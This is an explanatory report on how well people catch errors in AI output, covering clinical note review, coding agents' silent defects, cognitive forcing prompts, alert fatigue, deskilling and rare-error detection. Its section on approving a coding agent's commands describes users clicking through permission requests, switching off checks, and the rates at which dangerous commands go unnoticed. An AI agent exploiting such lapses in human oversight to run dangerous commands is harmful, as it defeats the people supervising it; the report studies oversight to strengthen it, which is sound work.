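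Doctors did much worse in a simulation that Ashoo describes, published in September 2026. Junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Some of the emergency doctors may have been more senior, but they also had a chart and a recent memory of the child to compare with the draft. Someone checking a general medical claim has to know the answer already or look it up.

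Other studies of clinical documents show that review can remove many errors but still leave new problems. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited drafts written by physicians and by an AI system. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts, which ended up more complete but had slightly more invented content.

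Editing an AI draft can also remove useful content. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a Korean experiment in which six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 test cases with and without an AI draft. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, assessors rated the AI drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterwards. Notes written without AI scored 4.03.

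Yesil gives no figure for the time doctors spent editing. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft note.

### Code that passes its tests

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a change to a program, edits the files and runs tests by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with such an agent. Each participant received correct code, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and code with a silent defect that the checks missed.

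Participants easily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, such as confirming that the program worked, which could not have revealed the defect. Others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. In the insurance example, the first group would have tried an ordinary year, and the second would have seen a bill for £732 and not realized it was wrong. A better question would have helped only the first group, because the second needed to know the right answer.

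A failed check works rather like a diagnostic time-out, because it interrupts the work when something is wrong, but a silent defect causes no such interruption. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One began checking properly only after an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist. Another reported looking closely at an agent's work only when it wasn't working.

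Reviewers look at code for longer when they are told that an AI system wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated for some participants and not for others. The label increased the time participants' eyes rested on a passage by up to 60% for the more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone is reading, stayed about the same.

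The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues deliberately did not measure how many the participants found. The label may have had the same effect as telling residents to be careful, which added time without improving diagnosis. Fourteen participants used more specific information, the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Some checked the code against it as a requirement, which gave them at least part of a specification. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written. That shift is a poor strategy if the defect passes the tests.

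The planted errors in such studies can be very small. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers gave students AI-written code that was sensible apart from planted bugs, most of which were local changes. One bug of this kind, in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, made the code wait until an aircraft had reached both its limit on flying hours and its limit on flights, when reaching either should have triggered maintenance.

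In everyday software development, a person may not check the AI's code at all. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes enter the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that as signs of automation increased, human review declined and reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines. Review declined for changes both with and without traces of AI, so trust in AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. A larger volume of code might be part of it.

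*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial that measured how much time checking AI suggestions adds to live code review. When reviewers commented on a colleague's code, an AI system suggested a patch. Reviewers who could see these patches spent 5.5% longer on each change because they felt responsible for checking the patch as well. The extra time disappeared when the team hid the patches unless reviewers chose to open them. The trial was about speed, so we can't tell from it whether the extra checking caught errors.

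### Forcing functions in writing and data generation

Two experiments have tested cognitive forcing on longer AI-written text. In the larger one, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying council meeting minutes. For each task, an AI system produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. Participants judged how ready the work was, responded to a prompt, then judged it again and wrote down any problems.

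The first of four groups had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. The second chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The third did both, and the fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

People with the assumptions prompt gave the most accurate feedback and missed the fewest errors. They did significantly better on both measures than people with the what-if prompt, but not significantly better than people with no prompt. The groups rated their workload about equally. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, so relying on their opinions would again have led to choosing the worse prompt.

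The two prompts also differed in how specific they were. An AI system wrote the assumption questions separately for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions came from a template. The result therefore fits the idea that specific questions work better than general ones. Ghosh and colleagues attribute it instead to the kind of thinking each prompt requires, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

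The paper's adjusted analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, contradicts its raw results. It puts the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback at 0.45 times those of the group with no prompt, and it ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results. It also makes faulty plans easier to judge than sound ones, when the raw results show they were harder. Most likely, the analysis was mistakenly set up to predict inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement compared with no prompt.

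Drop-outs are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, yet 60 people finished in the no-prompt group and only 45 in the assumptions group. The people who finished may have been more patient than those who dropped out.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing on 34 people who were writing example conversations to train a customer support chatbot. In each of eight tasks, participants asked questions an employee might ask, such as about home internet expenses, and an AI system drafted answers from a company document. Participants could read the document and had to correct the answers. One forcing design used highlighting, another had participants come up with their own answer, and the third had them read first.

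Forcing improved the overall quality of the conversations but did not significantly reduce the damage when the AI's answer contained a hallucination. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's answer to it, even when the two contradicted each other.

Answer-first review of a diagnosis largely avoids this failure because the doctor has to choose one final answer, whereas a paragraph can contain two contradictory answers. For longer text, the procedure probably also needs to require the reviewer to resolve each contradiction before submitting. Ashktorab and colleagues did not test such a requirement.

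### What each clinical procedure needs

The table shows how each clinical procedure might work for AI-written text, code or plans. "Inferred" means that the argument for applying a procedure to AI output is based on the medical trials.

| Clinical procedure | Equivalent for AI output | Evidence for the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to slow down | A label saying that AI wrote the passage | Partly tested: people looked for longer, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure errors found |
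| Diagnostic time-out | A stop after a failed check or before an action that nobody can undo | Partly tested: failed checks prompted scrutiny; stops before actions are inferred |
| Deliberate reflection | Evidence for and against a doubtful claim, and for its alternatives | Inferred |
| Debiasing checklist | General questions, such as "what if this step fails?" | Tested with one such question, with no clear benefit |
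| Content checklist | A list of known error types and of facts that must appear | Inferred; the assumptions prompt is the nearest test |
| Training on look-alike diseases | Practice on pairs of correct and incorrect outputs | Inferred |
| Answer-first review | Writing the answer, or the expected test result, before seeing the output | Tested on support answers, with no significant protection from hallucinations |

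All of these procedures depend to some degree on access to the source evidence. A reviewer with only the finished text can check whether it is consistent and plausible, but hallucinations and wrong expansions are often both. She needs the chart, the cited document or the specification, preferably open to the relevant part beside the output. Without it, deliberate reflection can't work, because she would have nothing to list in the columns for and against. A content checklist would also lose much of its value, as it did for doctors who couldn't re-examine the heart simulator.

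Subject knowledge matters just as much. Dissanayake's participants sometimes saw evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it. Answer-first review depends on subject knowledge especially, because a reviewer who couldn't have written the answer herself will commit to a guess. Training on look-alike errors could supply some of this knowledge, but only if the AI system keeps making the same kinds of error, and an update might change them.

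A bounded set of alternatives is harder to arrange. A doctor can list the common causes of jaundice, but nobody can list every way a report or a program might be wrong. The reviewer can narrow the possibilities by checking one claim at a time. The patient's chart either supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and an abbreviation has only a few possible meanings. With code, she can ask what result would violate each requirement in the specification, though this will miss errors that the specification doesn't cover.

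Agent actions resemble a diagnosis less than text or code does. A doctor who changes her mind can usually correct the notes, but a reviewer can't correct a payment the agent has already sent. Ghosh's plan review moves the check earlier, which makes sense when actions are hard to reverse. It only works if the agent then follows the plan, and in Ghosh's experiment the draft always followed it. Asking for approval before every command would let reviewers catch departures from the plan, but people may stop reading prompts they see all day.

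The procedures also take different amounts of time. Deliberate reflection takes minutes, and answering before seeing the AI's output can take nearly as long as doing the task without AI, but a specific question may take seconds.

### Choosing what to check among 200 outputs a day

Suppose a reviewer has 200 outputs to check each day and reads each for two minutes, which takes six hours and 40 minutes in total. Adding five minutes of structured reflection on every output would bring the total to more than 23 hours. Reflecting on only one output in ten would bring it to eight hours and 20 minutes, which is long but possible. If each output were a clinical note that took 4.5 minutes to edit, the ordinary review alone would take 15 hours.

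If she can reflect on only 20 of the 200 outputs, which 20 she chooses matters a great deal. Suppose ten of the 200 still contain an error after ordinary reading, and she would find six of those ten by reflecting on them.

| Outputs that get five more minutes | Extra minutes | Faulty outputs among them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 at random | 100 | 1 | 0.6 |
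| 20 with the highest risk score, if the score picks out half the faulty ones | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 that the reviewer chooses | 100 | 1.1 to 4.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |

Random selection cuts both the work and the benefit by 90%, so it takes as much time per error found as checking everything. It is still useful for measurement. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would examine 400 randomly chosen outputs, and the errors she found would give a minimum estimate of how many get through ordinary review.

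Risk-based selection finds more errors if the risk score predicts them well. The score might use the type of document, the harm an error could do, the presence of abbreviations, or disagreement between two AI systems that worked independently. But a score based on past errors will tend to miss new kinds. High-stakes outputs also deserve closer review even if they are no more likely than others to be wrong, and this may prevent more harm without increasing the number of errors found.

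The range for reviewer-chosen selection comes from medical experiments on how well doctors' doubts singled out their errors. The low figure assumes that reviewers are only slightly more likely to select faulty outputs than sound ones, as with Staal's residents when they decided what to look up. The high figure assumes that reviewers are about six times as likely to select faulty outputs, as with Monteiro's residents when they chose which diagnoses to revise, but those residents had first gone back over every case. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because errors that survive an ordinary reading are mostly ones that raised no doubt. For example, Dissanayake's participants were often confident about silent defects.

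No published trial seems to have compared the three methods on AI output. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), most wanted to review selectively. Eleven preferred to check in only at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened, even though 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. A sensible starting point would be to choose most of the 20 by risk and a few at random to catch what the risk score misses.

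Applying a procedure to only some outputs may change how reviewers treat the rest. When some tasks had made Ashktorab's participants formulate an answer, they used more of the AI's text on tasks without forcing, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort. Reviewers might also assume that an output with a low risk score is safe, as Jabbour's clinicians seem to have done when the AI withheld a prediction.

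Alternatively, the reviewer could spend her 100 minutes on one quick check of all 200 outputs. Thirty seconds each would be enough to compare a few abbreviations with the source. In the discharge trial, doctors missed 16 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Where such errors are common, this check might therefore find more errors than five minutes of reflection on each of 20 documents, but it would find almost no errors of other kinds.

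## Whether the benefits fade with repeated use

A reviewer who has just learned to compare abbreviations with the patient's chart will probably do it carefully for a day or two. At 200 outputs a day, she will have checked about 12,000 after three months, and may no longer check them the same way. Most of the medical experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether a benefit lasts through that much use. Performance can fall for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

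### Four kinds of decline

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. If software displays the question "Which test result supports this?" beside every statement in a hospital summary, the reviewer looks up the result the first time. By the five-hundredth time, she may click past the question without reading it, even though she isn't tired and would still answer a new question properly.

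Fatigue builds up during a shift and affects everything a reviewer does, including how she responds to questions she has never seen before. Psychologists call a decline in detection over a continuous period of monitoring a vigilance decrement.

Reviewers forget their training as time passes after the course, even if they review nothing. Sherbino tested nine students two weeks after their seminar, and they may have shown this forgetting.

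A reviewer who relies on the AI may lose skill because she rarely works out answers herself. Her results with the AI may look as good as ever, so nobody notices the loss until the AI is wrong or unavailable.

| Kind of decline | When performance falls | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | With each repetition of the same prompt | A break from the prompt, or a change in it |
| Fatigue | With hours worked, on new prompts as well as familiar ones | Rest |
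| Forgetting | With time since training | A refresher |
| Loss of skill | Over weeks or months, in work done without AI | Practice without AI |

Rest reduces both habituation and fatigue, so a reviewer who does better on Monday morning could have had either. Showing her an unfamiliar prompt late in the day is more informative. If she responds to it as well as she would have in the morning, she is habituated to the old prompt rather than tired.

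She may also have learned that the prompt is rarely useful. If the question about test results has led to one correction in 500 uses, skipping it may be reasonable. On a graph, her skipping can look just like habituation, but changing the prompt's colour won't help for long if the prompt is still rarely useful.

### Diagnostic tools in routine use

None of the diagnostic trials discussed so far tracked accuracy with the same tool over weeks of routine work. Two studies came fairly close. The TWED checklist was used in Malaysia for three months, but Chew and colleagues did not measure accuracy there. The diagnostic pauses in Boston ran for nine months, but the whole practice received only about one alert every two days, so few clinicians can have seen enough of them to habituate.

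The evidence on repeated use therefore comes mostly from other kinds of prompt, such as reminders in medical records and security warnings on phones. This evidence is indirect because responding to these prompts usually takes less thought than reconsidering a diagnosis. A person who stops reading security warnings might still reconsider diagnoses carefully, or might stop doing so even sooner because it takes more effort.

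### Reminders in medical records

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. When a patient might qualify for a particular clinical trial, an alert appeared in the medical record and the physician could refer the patient. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that physicians responded to about 50% of alerts at first and 35% at the end. The rate fell by 2.7% in each two-week period before levelling off. (A later paper gives this as 2.7% a week, but at that rate fewer than 20% of alerts would have had a response by the end.)

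Referrals, which the alerts were meant to prompt, fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. An organisation that counted only responses would have seen a modest decline and missed most of the problem. The same could happen with reviewers who keep answering a prompt after they have stopped checking anything.

The fall could have causes other than habituation. A physician may see the same patients again and already know that they don't qualify or don't want to take part, and the most suitable patients may have joined early on. Embi and Leonard did not withdraw the alerts for a while or change their appearance, so their data can't separate these explanations.

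Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish two things that people call alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, which is much the same as habituation. They studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, with more than 1.2 million reminders for care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

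If clinicians habituate, they should accept a new reminder most often in its first months and less often after that. Six new reminders had enough data to test this, and only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed the pattern. Its acceptance probably fell because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

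Overload fitted the data better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With four, she would accept 14% and act on 0.56, and with five she would act on 0.49. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

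But the causation may run the other way. A clinician who ignores a reminder about a vaccine is likely to see the reminder again at the next visit, whereas one who gives the vaccine isn't. Low acceptance would then cause both the repeats and the pile-up of reminders. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, which can't show which way the causation runs.

Their result on habituation is also weaker than it looks. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. They may have habituated to reminders in general long before the six new ones arrived, in which case their responses to the new ones would show no early peak followed by a decline. *The Fog of Warnings* gives some support to this. In its experiments, habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, but less so when the warnings looked or worked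 differently from the notifications. If a new debiasing prompt looks like every other box on a reviewer's screen, the reviewer may therefore already be habituated to it on the first day.

### Security warnings over three weeks

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In the first of its two experiments, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days and rated the severity of security warnings. Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling as they appeared.

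An eye tracker recorded how many places people looked at on each warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. It recovered a little overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. It fell more slowly for warnings that changed. The researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day. A tired person should respond less to those too, so comparing them with the repeated pictures separated habituation from fatigue.

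The second experiment tested whether people obeyed warnings on their own phones. For 15 weekdays, students downloaded and ranked three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose permissions included deleting their photos, charging their credit card, recording them at any time or selling their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew this.

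| Warning's appearance | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed every time | 87% | 76% |

The students saw only about five warnings a day. Each unchanging warning reduced the odds of a refusal by less than 3%, but over about 70 warnings the refusal rate fell from 87% to roughly 50%. A small decline per prompt would add up much faster for someone who sees 200 prompts a day.

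Some of the fall probably came from students learning that refusing an app meant finding another one, and that nothing bad happened when they accepted risky apps. But both groups had the same experience, and students were randomly assigned to a kind of warning, so the 21-point gap at the end is better evidence of habituation than the fall itself. However, the analysis excludes 32 of the original 134 students, who dropped out in about the first week, and this could have made the two groups less alike.

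Students' odds of refusing a risky app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, but this estimate only just passes a lenient test of significance. The brain scans and eye tracking also showed recovery after a night's rest, which makes the result more believable. Changing the warnings slowed the decline, but Vance and colleagues found no sign that it improved the recovery.

Prompts shown to reviewers could also vary in appearance, but the benefit might be smaller. The students already knew which permissions to refuse, so they only had to read the warning. A reviewer who notices a red box still has to find out what is wrong with the document. Changing the question itself might keep her attention and direct it to something worth checking. Ghosh's experiment did this with AI-written questions about the assumptions behind each step of a plan, but participants didn't see the prompts for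 long enough to show whether the changes keep people attentive.

### Procedures that never worked in the first place

A procedure can also fail from the start if an organisation introduces it badly, and surgical checklists may be an example. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could be due to chance.

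The Ontario figures come from a single three-month period soon after each hospital adopted the checklist, and these were different hospitals from the first eight. To show that the benefit wore off as the checklist became routine, the same hospitals would have had to improve and then get worse. Staff in Ontario may instead have ticked the boxes without having the conversations that the checklist was meant to start. The Ontario hospitals also had fewer deaths and complications to prevent, and the first study had no control group, so it may have exaggerated the benefit.

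A team that has habituated to a checklist might respond to a new version, while a team that never learned what the checklist was for needs training or a better checklist. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who dismissed alerts because the alerts came at a bad time or had nothing to do with the patient. Because those problems would exist on the first day, an organisation should look at how people responded in the first week before blaming habituation.

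### An emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

AI tools can fall out of use even when their advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Nature Medicine trial of SHAKED, which combines several language models to advise emergency doctors. The trial included 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of a busy hospital, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

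Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each hour on shift. A doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the drop in use to tired doctors, which is plausible within a shift. But tiredness during shifts doesn't by itself explain why use also fell from week to week, since every week includes the early hours of shifts. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which patients the tool could help with. They were about three times as likely to use it when seeking a radiology consultation, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it and not just giving up on it. Even the fall within shifts might partly reflect a growing queue of patients or the number of times a doctor had already opened the tool that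 day.

The trial measured how often doctors opened the tool, not how well they judged its advice, so it isn't evidence that they became less vigilant. But if doctors stop opening a tool that is nearly always right, reviewers may also stop opening an optional checklist from which they usually learn nothing new. This may happen first at the end of a shift, when they need the checklist most.

### Approving an agent's commands

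Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading, but a high approval rate alone doesn't prove this.

Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous. A careful user rejects those 20 and ten harmless ones. A careless user rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the commands, but the careless user catches fewer than one dangerous command on average. Telling the two users apart requires checking their decisions on commands known to be dangerous.

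Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

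The decline could be due to either habituation or fatigue, which are hard to separate because the number of requests and the time worked rise together within a session. It could also be due to differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the command's position at random. People who click through requests without reading them may reach the fiftieth sooner than people who read, so the late figures may include more of them.

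Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would still have missed most of them if their performance had never declined. Commands are hard to read, and nearly all of them are harmless. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, although they knew that somebody was evaluating them.

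Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. This shows that people who approve nearly every command will still engage with a different kind of request, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error. Plans come less often and are easier to understand than commands, and the user probably has an opinion about them.

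Many users avoid having to approve commands by switching off the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. People can turn off a safeguard because it annoys them, even if they haven't habituated to it.

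Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall in longer sessions. These figures come from Anthropic's own product announcement, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is so large that modest flaws in the test wouldn't reverse it.

Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new users. The Decoder reports that, in data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention.

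Experienced users may have switched from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That might be a better use of their attention, but we can't tell from the interruptions how many errors these users caught. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from people who try the agent a few times, and they probably give it harder tasks.

### The Nairobi clinics

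The best counter-example comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi where an AI system checks clinicians' work. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the system, which runs on GPT-4o. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

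The system reads the clinician's notes in the background whenever she finishes an important part of the record. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she can choose to read about, and a red alert is a pop-up she must acknowledge before continuing. She makes the first decision herself, so the arrangement partly resembles answer-first review.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with an instruction to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

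Physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the AI. These effects grew after an initial period in which Penda was still adjusting the system, once managers had begun actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The share of visits in which clinicians with the AI initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

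Korom and colleagues take the second result to mean that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the AI flagged them. That is possible, but Penda had been tuning the alert thresholds, and more lenient thresholds would produce fewer red alerts. Clinicians may also have learned to avoid triggering alerts. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert by design, so recording them earlier would reduce alerts. Doing so improves care, but not necessarily diagnosis.

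Penda's earlier attempts show how much the implementation mattered. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. While designing the second version, the developers tried delaying the check until the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another test, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next before the clinician had finished typing. Clinicians would have had good reason to ignore such a system, and a graph of their responses might have looked like habituation.

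Nobody has isolated what kept the benefit from fading. The alerts interrupted clinicians only for serious problems, and their text was specific to each patient, so it varied more than a fixed warning does. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, far more often than most clinicians accept ordinary reminders.

Patients' health did not clearly improve. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the AI said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, gives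 the rates as 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it. NPR reports a 23% decrease, which may be an adjusted figure, but that wasn't statistically significant either.

One of the researchers says treatment failure was so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, so the result doesn't show that the AI was useless to patients. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped run the trial, says the tool improved the quality of clinical decisions. The trial began about three months after Penda introduced this version, so the benefit to clinicians' work had not disappeared by then, though three to six months is short compared with a career.

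### Losing the skill to check

The Nairobi clinicians may have gained skill from their alerts rather than lost it. Writing their own notes and plans before the AI commented may have helped. People who are shown the AI's answer before or during their work get less practice at finding things for themselves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, reports what may be a loss of skill. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

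Measuring unaided work is the right way to look for loss of skill, since the AI would otherwise hide it. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, may also have changed. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose skills built up over years. They may have kept their skills but fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to highlight something. If so, they might recover quickly once they got used to working without it.

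An organisation that uses AI could also detect a loss of skill by sampling reviewers' first answers. If a reviewer's first answers get worse over several months while her final answers stay as good as before, the AI's help is probably masking the loss.

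## Rare errors and planted test cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. As an AI system makes fewer errors, a reviewer can therefore miss a larger share of them, even if the reviewer is rested, well trained and as skilled as ever. Unlike habituation to prompts, this effect doesn't depend on how often the reviewer has seen a particular box or question. Airports try to counter it by showing baggage screeners images of fake weapons. An organisation could similarly plant known errors in a reviewer's queue.

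### How rarity raises the miss rate

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched for a target that was present 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. The table applies the participants' miss rates to a reviewer checking 1,000 AI outputs.

| Outputs with an error | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share missed | Errors that get through |
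|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The best AI system still leaves the fewest uncorrected errors, but each error it makes is more likely to get past the reviewer. She also has to read 1,000 outputs to remove seven errors, whereas reading the same number removed 84 when errors were more common. These miss rates come from a visual search task, so the figures for AI-written text could be quite different.

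A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors in general. An AI system that makes some error in 1% of its outputs might confuse two drug names in only one output in 10,000. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted targets 92% of the time if they appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time if they appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Their study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency.

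### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates two causes of misses. One is low sensitivity, or trouble telling targets from everything else, as when a reviewer can't tell a faulty summary from a sound one. The other is a high decision threshold. A reviewer with a high threshold needs a lot of evidence before she reports an error, so she may notice an odd phrase and let it pass.

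The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. If an odd phrase appears in 40% of faulty summaries and 2% of sound ones, its likelihood ratio is 20.

Let *p* be the AI's error rate. Before the reviewer looks at an output, the odds that it is faulty are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. Flagging the output is cheaper on average if the resulting odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected cost should therefore flag an output when

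likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 when half the outputs are wrong, 9 when 10% are, and 99 when 1% are. The odd phrase would justify a flag at the 10% error rate, but at 1% it would do so only if a miss were at least five times as bad as a false alarm.

The next table shows what happens if a reviewer follows this rule and her sensitivity never changes. It assumes that the evidence from faulty and sound outputs forms two equally wide bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart.

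| Error rate | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Errors missed | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | Equal | 9 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times as high | 5 | 42% | 4% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and the error rate is 1%, a reviewer who followed the rule perfectly would miss nine errors in ten. She would catch more if she were convinced that misses are much worse than false alarms, but telling her to concentrate wouldn't help, because she isn't being careless. Misses often are much worse with AI output, where a false alarm may take a minute to check against the source document and a miss may harm a patient.

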